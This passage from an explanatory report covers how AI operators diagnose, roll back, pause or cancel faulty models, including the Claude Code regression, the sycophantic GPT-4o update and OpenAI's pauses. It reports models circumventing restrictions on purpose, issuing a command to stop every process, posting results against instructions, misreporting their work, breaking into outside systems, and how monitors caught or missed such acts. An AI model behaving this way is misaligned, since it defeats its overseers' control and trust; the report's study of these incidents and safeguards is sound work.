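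Ablation worked here because the possible causes were a short list of sentences that engineers could remove one by one. There was no such list for the reasoning bug, and finding it depended much more on users. Anthropic credits the people who sent feedback from inside the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online. In its 2025 status log, Anthropic also thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs.

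### A customer's analysis of 6,852 sessions

One group of customers had investigated the problem themselves. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a long complaint on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports for Claude Code. Ben Vanik did the data analysis, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). Claude wrote the complaint from the logs of 6,852 sessions, and the full text is available as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

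The logs recorded 234,760 tool calls, so Vanik could measure how Claude worked as well as how it seemed to its user. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit between January 30 and February 12, but only 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. LeadDev reports that Laurenzo concluded Claude had switched from researching first to editing first.

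The analysis attributed the problem to shorter reasoning. This was hard to check directly because Claude Code had stopped showing users the reasoning text in early March. But each block of reasoning carries a string of data called a signature. In the 7,146 blocks where both the signature and the reasoning were available, their lengths had a correlation of 0.97. Vanik used the signatures' lengths to estimate that the typical block of reasoning had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February.

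Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed part of this in a reply also posted on the forum Hacker News. Cherny wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned, and suggested that Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning when reading the logs. Cherny did accept that two other changes would have affected the amount of reasoning: the medium effort default and "adaptive thinking", introduced on February 9 with Opus 4.6, which lets the model decide how long to think.

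The hidden text doesn't explain the main result, although the objection is fair. Vanik counted file reads and edits from the tool calls, which the logs recorded whether or not the reasoning was visible. The estimated fall in reasoning also came before the company began hiding it.

The analysis has other weaknesses. Claude had deleted Vanik's January logs, so the "good" period covers two weeks and, judging from the published percentages, about 1,200 edits, compared with roughly 15,000 in the bad period. The work had also changed. In early March the user went from running a few sessions at once to five to ten or more across ten projects. Another measure counted phrases such as "should I continue?", which rose from zero before March 8 to 173 in the following weeks. But Vanik had compiled the list of phrases from incidents in the bad period, so it was bound to fit that period best.

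### What the postmortem left open

Anthropic's April postmortem confirmed that Claude Code had become worse in March, partly because it reasoned less by default. It also revealed the reasoning bug, which neither Vanik's analysis nor Cherny's reply had identified. The bug was already affecting users when Cherny replied, since the reply describes medium effort as still the default. Having one correct explanation may have made it easier to overlook a second, though Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

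The postmortem did not support the claim that hiding the reasoning had harmed quality, or the common suspicion among users that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Vanik's logs are ambiguous about rationing. Estimated reasoning varied more by hour after March 8, with low points in the early evening on the US west coast, but on average it was lower outside working hours than during them. Anthropic denied that limits on computing power were behind the effort change, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Logs from one customer can't establish Anthropic's motive, because lower effort saves computing power whatever the reason for it.

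Users have also complained that Claude Code hands some of its subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model (InfoQ, 2026). The postmortem doesn't discuss this.

The largest gap concerns February, when reads per edit in Vanik's weekly figures fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16. They stood at 2.5 in the week of March 2. Most of the decline therefore came before March 4, when the first of Anthropic's three faults began. Something else must explain the earlier drop, and possible causes include the new model, adaptive thinking and a change in the kind of work Vanik was doing.

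Some separate evidence implicates adaptive thinking. In a later post, Cherny said he had read five transcripts from another user who had complained. Every request had used high effort, so the default effort level was not to blame. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny said the team was investigating and suggested switching adaptive thinking off in the meantime. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts tried it and soon reported similar poor results.

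The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so it neither confirms nor rules out this explanation. With adaptive thinking, how long the model reasons depends partly on its training. If training led it to reason for the wrong length of time, some of the February decline could have come from the weights after all.

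## Rolling back to an earlier model

A rollback returns a service to an earlier version of its model, code or settings. It needs much less diagnosis than most repairs because the operator has to know only that the earlier version lacks the fault, not which later change caused it. In September 2025, Anthropic rolled back code for Sonnet 4 even though its engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on that model. Rollbacks ended about 15% of the severe generative AI incidents in Microsoft's sample.

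### What a rollback requires

The operator needs a good earlier version that it can still run. Stored weights alone are not enough, because a company that archives its weights but overwrites its system prompt every week cannot restore the old product exactly.

Rolling back also requires spare chips, which are scarce, because both versions have to run at once during the switch. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to make room for new ones. In September 2026, Google closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users for a similar reason.

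The earlier version must also work with the software and data around it. When Google replaced its Antigravity agent that same month, it changed the names and inputs of most of the built-in tools. A deployer that ran those tools on its own machines had to rewrite its code for the new agent, and would have had to restore the old code to go back. It had 18 days to do so before the older agent's scheduled shutdown on October 5. Similarly, an engineer who rolled back an embedding model but kept the document index built with the newer one would recreate the mismatch that caused the nine-day search failure.

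Finally, someone must have the authority to order a rollback, including on a weekend. A rollback usually reverses another team's launch, and that team may have good test results to support keeping the new model.

The rollback procedure is fairly standard. Engineers compare the date of the first complaints with the record of recent changes, pick a version from before that date and, if they have time, rerun some of the failing inputs on it. They load the earlier version onto part of the system, send it a small share of traffic, and increase the share while watching for new errors. They should also keep the faulty version and its logs.

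A deployer that rents its model can do something similar. In Microsoft's side-by-side method for moving to a new model, the customer sets up a second deployment, tests it, switches the traffic to it and then deletes the first. If the customer keeps the first deployment for a few weeks, it can switch the traffic back during that time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people even when it should have disagreed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

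OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and a program scores them using several reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the relative weights of the signals strongly affect how the trained model behaves.

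As a hypothetical example, suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If accuracy counts for 40% and approval for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.60.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, which carries details from earlier conversations into new ones. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory increased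 the sycophancy in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

In the usual checks before launch, the update generally scored well on fixed evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which a small group gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which the company had just trained the model to earn, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was better.

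None of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style. OpenAI trusted the favourable metrics over these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a programmer's commentary on the company's account, Willison (2025) agrees and considers this OpenAI's biggest mistake.

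OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

OpenAI restored the service before it knew exactly what had gone wrong. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account of May 2 was more cautious. It gave an "early assessment" that each of the combined changes "may have played a part", and said that OpenAI was still working to understand the failure fully.

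The behaviour improved after the rollback, which was some evidence that the update had caused the problem but did not show which part of it was responsible. Even if the update had contained only three changes, there would be eight possible combinations of them. OpenAI already had the versions with none and all of the changes, which would leave six to train and test, minus any it had kept from its earlier trials. Removing lines from a system prompt one at a time, as Anthropic did in 2026, takes far less work.

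### What a rollback can't restore

Rolling back an update removes its good changes along with the bad ones, so a company loses more when it has bundled many changes into one release. When OpenAI rolled back the April update to ChatGPT, users lost any improvements from fresher data and better use of memory, and OpenAI had to decide which parts to try again.

A rollback also fails if the fault is older than the version the operator restores. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. A critic quoted by VentureBeat later argued that training on human feedback had made the model in general especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. If so, the rollback only reduced sycophancy to its earlier level. Similarly, returning to a version from before August 2025 could have restored the old workaround for Anthropic's compiler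 bug, which would have stopped the symptoms but left the bug in place.

A developer has even less control over a model with public weights. If Moonshot AI found a serious fault in Kimi K2, it could withdraw the model from its own service and publish corrected weights, but it could not delete the copies others had already downloaded. Each user would have to decide whether to change versions, and some would never hear about the fault.

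A rollback doesn't undo what the newer model has already done. Someone who quit a job on a flattering chatbot's advice doesn't get the job back. The problem is greater for agents that send emails, delete files or make purchases. Restoring the earlier model prevents further mistakes of the same kind, but the organization still has to find the affected customers and correct each action separately, where possible.

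### Knight Capital's mistaken reversion

A failure at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012 shows that rolling back a system can undo little of the damage and can even add to it. The system was an automated order router that contained no AI model. It split customers' orders to buy or sell shares into smaller orders and sent these to trading venues. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

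In late July, Knight installed new code on the router in preparation for a New York Stock Exchange program. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on orders) that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg, the old function, no longer stopped when an order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted traded shares, and it had not retested Power Peg afterwards. If a customer ordered 1,000 shares, the seven updated servers would stop at 1,000, while the eighth would keep sending orders.

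When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began running Power Peg. Knight's engineers searched for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

Within about 45 minutes, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Stopping the router did not cancel the trades, which left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others. Knight lost over $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges from the SEC (2013), without admitting or denying most of the findings.

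The SEC doesn't estimate how much of the loss the reversion caused, and the eighth server alone would have caused a large one. The engineers' guess was also reasonable, since new code is usually the first thing to suspect. But they restored the old code without restoring the inputs that went with it. A deployer could make the same kind of mistake by restoring last month's model but keeping this month's system prompt and tools.

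Better diagnosis would have helped here, and it would not have required advanced tools. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them then or during the incident. Comparing the eight servers would also have shown that only one was malfunctioning. The SEC also pointed out that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the trading without a diagnosis.

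### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Users' habits also affect how disruptive it is to change versions. OpenAI learned this when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted at the time that consumer accounts lost the old models as soon as they received the new one.

Many users protested, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. On August 12 he announced that it was again available by default to all paying users, and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, attributes the reversal to a backlash against GPT-5's colder personality. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman also conceded that suddenly removing models people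 depended on for their work had been a mistake.

Some of the complaints may have been due to the router, the component that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each prompt. VentureBeat reports that it was broken at launch and sent prompts to the wrong version. With GPT-4o gone, ChatGPT users could not put the same question to both models, so they had no easy way to tell whether the new model was worse or the router was faulty.

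*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Of these, 402 (about 27%) showed signs of emotional attachment, such as companionship. In 93 posts, the writer also depended on the model for practical purposes. People described spending a lot of time learning its quirks and building prompts and working routines around its answers, and one called the sudden loss a huge blow to business. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) presents similar comments in Japanese and English, including one from a user who compared the change to losing a companion. Because the posts come from people who cared enough to write, they show what the attachment was like but not how common it was among users.

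OpenAI prepared better for GPT-4o's second removal. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that it had since made newer models warmer and more adjustable, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. Fifteen days is also too short to count as "plenty of notice". Business customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

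These events suggest that a rollback disrupts users much less if it happens early. The sycophantic update was fully in place for about three days before OpenAI began to remove it, so few people can have come to rely on it much. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. If an operator takes a year to discover a fault, many customers may have come to rely on the faulty version, and some may like it because of the fault. GPT-4o's defenders wanted to keep its warmth, which is hard to separate from the agreeableness that its critics considered dangerous.

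### Version pinning and retirement schedules

A deployer that rents its model can return to an earlier version only while a vendor still offers it. Most vendors let customers pin a version by naming one exact release in every request. The alternative is an alias, a general name that the vendor redirects as new releases appear. Google switched its alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so customers using the alias got a different model each time without changing anything.

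Pinning a model version keeps the weights constant, but the vendor still controls the serving layer. Microsoft promises that the weights and interface of a generally available model will stay fixed and that its security patches will not affect the output. Yet Anthropic's routing fault could have affected a customer who had pinned Sonnet 4 in August 2025.

Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI and the other large vendors publish how much notice they give before retiring a model, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets separate terms for models launched on Amazon's Bedrock service since September 7, 2026.

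| Service | Usual notice or lifetime | What happens to requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | At least 6 months' notice for general models, 3 for specialized variants, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | They fail, though some customers can arrange dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic API | At least 60 days' notice | They fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | Usually 18 months from launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before the end | Standard deployments move to a newer model unless the customer has forbidden it; otherwise they fail |
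| AWS Bedrock, newer models | 6 months' or 45 days' notice, depending on the model | They fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider |
| Google Gemini API | Varies by model | They fail or go to a newer model |

OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to retire a model faster than usual for safety, security or compliance reasons. OpenAI has also given less than its standard notice without publishing such a reason. On October 14, 2026, it announced that its API would stop serving two dated releases of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained that this was "without required notice".

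A deployer can test a replacement model in sixty days but may not discover its faults in use by then. Suppose a deployer learned on September 30, 2026, that Anthropic would retire Sonnet 4.5. It tested the recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5, and switched to it on November 16. On December 3, three days after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5, the deployer noticed that its help desk had started approving refunds it should have refused. The deployer could turn to Sonnet 4.6, which will remain available until at least February 2027, but it had never tried that model with its own prompts. Its best chance of getting Sonnet 4.5 back would be through a cloud service such as Amazon's, which sets its own retirement dates for Claude models.

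A model's retirement date can differ a good deal between services. Microsoft retired the August 2024 release of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, and moved customers' standard deployments to GPT-5.1. OpenAI's own API still serves that release and will until January 2027.

Customers can also lose a fallback by not using it. Once AWS schedules a model for retirement, existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. A deployer that keeps an old model only for emergencies should probably send it a few requests every week.

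Automatic replacement keeps a product running, but it creates a new source of unexplained changes. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and announced on October 8 that it was routing requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September, Google told users that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. But on November 2 it announced that it would route requests for 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash from December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

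A deployer that missed these announcements might see its product's answers change even though its code still named the old model. A failed request would at least have alerted someone. Microsoft lets customers choose between these outcomes through a setting with three options: upgrade when a new default appears, upgrade only when the old model is retired, or never upgrade and let the deployment stop working. The last option is inconvenient, but it ensures that the model never changes without the deployer's knowledge.

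Retiring a model also makes failures harder to diagnose. An engineer who suspects that a new model is worse at a task can't run the same inputs on the old one once the vendor has withdrawn it. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of such comparisons as one drawback of retiring models. It has promised to preserve the weights of its past models and hopes to make the models publicly available again, but it has given no date.

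The surest way for a deployer to keep an old version is to download a model with public weights and host it. No vendor can then retire the model, and the deployer can return to it for as long as it pays for the chips. The deployer should also archive the serving software, because an unsuitable version can make a model perform badly, as vLLM did with Kimi K2.

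## Pausing a product or cancelling a release

A rollback needs an earlier version that works, and sometimes there isn't one. The feature may be new, every version may share the fault, or the model may not have reached customers yet. The operator can then suspend some or all use of the product until something changes.

Suspending a product requires even less diagnosis than a rollback. The operator has to know which part of the product is causing harm and be able to stop that part, but doesn't need to know when the fault appeared or what introduced it.

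A company can switch off one feature and leave the rest of a product running, as Google did in 2024 when it stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It can also restrict who uses the product. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI did this because it was short of computing capacity, but the same step would limit the harm from a fault by keeping out new subscribers. A developer can also pause a model that only its own staff use, or cancel a launch before any customer has the model.

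### Apple's news summaries

Apple's AI features for phones and computers included a tool that summarized users' notifications. In December 2024, some readers saw a summary of a BBC alert that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The tool also turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". Willison (2024) believed that a small model running on the phone wrote these summaries, and argued that language models should not summarize headlines without human review.

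The BBC complained that month, but Apple did not respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple first promised an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a summary. Critics considered this too weak because the false headlines appeared next to publishers' logos. The tool then garbled a Washington Post story. In mid-January, about five weeks after the Mangione error, Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps. *Apple suspends generative AI news summaries worldwide amid media pressure* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the suspension was global. Other apps kept their summaries, now in italics.

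Apple announced that the test versions of its next software release would not show news summaries. A company can disable a feature on its own servers within minutes, but it may need a software update to disable one that runs on the phone, so people on the ordinary release presumably kept receiving the summaries for a while.

In its statement, Apple gave no cause and said only that it was working on improvements. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told the BBC that models sometimes make things up and that companies have no systematic way to prevent this apart from human oversight. That explains why such errors occur, but not why this tool made so many with news.

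Apple returned news notification summaries to its test software on July 22, 2025, after about six months. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that Apple claimed to have improved them. Users had to choose whether to turn them on for news apps, and each summary appeared in italics with a label. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, a red warning on the setup screen read "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information". Users could also report bad summaries. Apple later restored the feature for everyone in the finished version of iOS 26.

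Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, who considered the red warning the main change. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* soon reported more strange summaries. A few examples can't show whether the error rate had fallen, but they do show that the fault remained. Apple's changes mostly let readers decide whether to accept the risk, although false alerts could still appear under the BBC's name.

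### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause that customers would not have noticed. The company had given some staff access to an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that May.

OpenAI paused access to a model on trial after its monitoring showed that the model often kept trying when it hit a restriction, and sometimes found a way past it. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught the new behaviour. Its safety controls mostly checked one action at a time, so they could allow every step of a sequence that no one would have approved as a whole.

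Its engineers then used the failures they had seen to write new evaluations. They found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long sessions, and trained the model to do better. They added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session instead of single actions. If the monitor flags that the model may be getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. They also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

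Forgetting instructions is at best a partial explanation for the incidents. OpenAI reports that the training produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, which is the right kind of test for a suspected cause, but it gives no figures. Forgetting also can't explain an incident in which the model wrote, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was deliberately getting around a control.

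Before restoring access, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model through them again with new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In these, the model used a tool with fewer restrictions than the task required, looked around other machines without a good reason, and issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop. The severity ratings are OpenAI's own, and the last one seems to depend partly on luck, since the command failed only because it timed out.

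The model also may not try the same thing again in a replay, as OpenAI acknowledges, because its choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If it behaves well, the monitor has nothing to catch, so the run provides little evidence about how well the monitor works.

The number of replays matters too. If the safeguards missed 14% of serious actions, they would still catch the action in 20 replays out of 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score can't rule out a miss rate that high with much confidence. The engineers also already knew about the replayed situations, and Wei Wu's audits of a personal assistant did much better against known faults than new ones.

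OpenAI restored limited access and kept monitoring. It does not say how long the pause lasted. By July 20, staff had been using the model again for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the new monitoring had concentrated on staff use and on the training runs the company considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

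### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra release

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex in October. It cancelled the release on September 28. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

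It is worse for a model to take an action the user didn't request and leave it out of its report than to do either alone. For example, a user might ask the model to tidy a shared folder, and the model might also change who can open the folder without reporting it. The user might not find out until a colleague loses access.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the difficulty to a trade-off. Jain said the company had to find the line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into friction (quoted from the Journal in Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*). The explanation is plausible, since a model that gives up less easily will also push past some obstacles it should respect. But it doesn't identify which part of the training caused the regression, and it explains the overstepping better than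 the dishonesty.

OpenAI could cancel the launch without that answer. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only improvements they had never used, and nobody had built habits around the new model the way users had around GPT-4o. Cancelling kept customers on the existing model, as a rollback would have, without switching any traffic.

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra permanently and moved its effort to future models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay, which is a fair description of the product line. The safety report for the next version, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), is dated November 17, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched. GPT-6.2 Astra also had known faults, but OpenAI considered them acceptable.

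### Conditions for returning to service

An organization that suspends a system has to decide when to bring it back. If investigators have found the root cause, they can fix it and test the fix. If they haven't, the organization needs another standard for deciding whether the system can return.

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders made the strictest proposal, that Apple keep the news summaries off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. If Bright is right that only human oversight can guarantee this, Apple would have needed a person to check every summary, or would have had to keep the feature off permanently. A more practical standard would have been a maximum error rate, with publishers or other outsiders checking a sample of the summaries.

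After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then went through the workloads one by one and let each resume once it met new rules, such as stronger isolation from the internet. A company can apply such rules without knowing why a model misbehaved, because they limit what the model can reach. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release.

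OpenAI prioritized moving its safety research to the new systems. This was sensible because researchers usually have to run a model to find out what is wrong with it, so a total shutdown would have stopped the investigation too.

The company also made pausing the default when nobody yet knows what is happening. When its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. At Knight Capital, by contrast, the router kept trading while engineers looked for the cause.

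The condition for ending a later pause was vaguer. In September, OpenAI halted training again and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). One trigger was an agent that had escaped a network restriction during training. According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the training already penalized such escapes, so the most obvious remedy had not been enough. OpenAI decided to abandon that run and start a new one with more alignment work.

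OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model with dangerous capabilities above a set threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. "Sufficiently minimized" leaves a lot to judgement, and the people judging also want to ship the product. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation, proposes requiring a structured written safety argument before a major reinforcement learning run continues. If the company published that argument, outsiders would at least have something specific to dispute.

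### What a pause costs

A pause stops the faulty system from doing further harm while engineers keep looking for the cause. Like a rollback, it can't undo earlier harm. During its trial, the long-running model posted a result publicly despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI withdrew the post quickly, but other people had already used the method in their own work.

How disruptive a pause is depends mainly on who relies on the system. Apple's summaries were optional and worked only on recent iPhones, and readers could still see the original headlines, so users lost very little when Apple switched the summaries off. A company whose help desk runs on a model would have a harder time, because it would have to send every customer to human staff and may no longer employ enough of them.

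Pauses burden developers mainly with delay and engineering work. OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Much of that spending will continue after the pauses end, so it is partly due to the safeguards themselves.

Competitors may also gain from a pause. OpenAI says its pauses have hurt it competitively and argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That is reasonable, but OpenAI would also benefit if its rivals slowed down, and there are no public figures for what it lost. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed a coordinated pause with other developers, though agreement looks difficult. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says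 the company may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risks have changed and announcing the adjustment publicly.

### Whether failures can be found without a release

A more serious objection is that holding a model back also hides its faults. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer has to release a model to some people to learn how it fails. What happened with its long-running model supports this, since existing tests had missed the problem and a trial with real work revealed it. Pre-launch tests also missed ChatGPT's sycophancy in 2025.

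Small trials can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one session out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of showing it. The developer would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance. Some faults will therefore appear only after a wide release, even if the trial was careful.

But this argument supports starting small and watching closely, and it gives little reason to keep a product running once the fault is known. OpenAI's staff trial worked because few people had access, a monitor recorded what happened, and the company could stop the trial. Internal testing revealed the GPT-6.1 Astra regressions before any customer had the model. Apple learned about its errors from the public and left the summaries on for weeks after the BBC complained, when it had little left to learn about whether they were reliable.

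## Changing behaviour with instructions and filters

Operators who want to avoid pausing a product often try to steer the model first, by adding a line to the system prompt or installing a filter that blocks certain requests or answers. Either change can take only minutes and requires no retraining. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update.

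An instruction in a prompt is also easy to remove. In February 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer said the company had "immediately reverted" the instruction once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

### How a prompt line and a filter work

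A language model picks each word based on all the text before it, including the system prompt. Adding a sentence to the system prompt changes which words are likely but not the model's weights, so if the model learned a bad habit in training, it still has it. The habit can return when someone deletes the sentence, when a long conversation gives the model a lot of other text to follow, or when the sentence's wording doesn't cover a request.

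A filter is separate software that checks a request or an answer, using a list of words or a second model, and blocks whatever fails the check. After Grok began posting antisemitic remarks in July 2025, its official account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Such a filter can keep these posts off the site, but it doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the model can go on writing them.

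Filters also block harmless material, and when the fault is rare, harmless material can make up most of what they block. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful answers but wrongly blocks 1% of the others. In a million answers, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the blocked answers are harmless.

A line added to the prompt can go wrong in four main ways. For example, the deployer of the hypothetical help desk that started approving refunds it should have refused might add the line "Never approve a refund without a receipt".

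- The model may ignore the line in some contexts. OpenAI found in 2026 that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long sessions, so the help desk might obey for ten messages and then forget.
- It may overcorrect, and start refusing customers who do have receipts.
- It may get worse at something unrelated, as Claude Code did at coding when Anthropic limited the length of its answers.
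- The line may work well enough that nobody looks for the cause. Two years later it is still in the prompt, although the refund policy has changed.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI both trains Grok and runs it as a reply bot on Musk's social network, X. On May 14, 2025, the bot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts. One of them, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), was a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI's statement, which IT-Online quotes, blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

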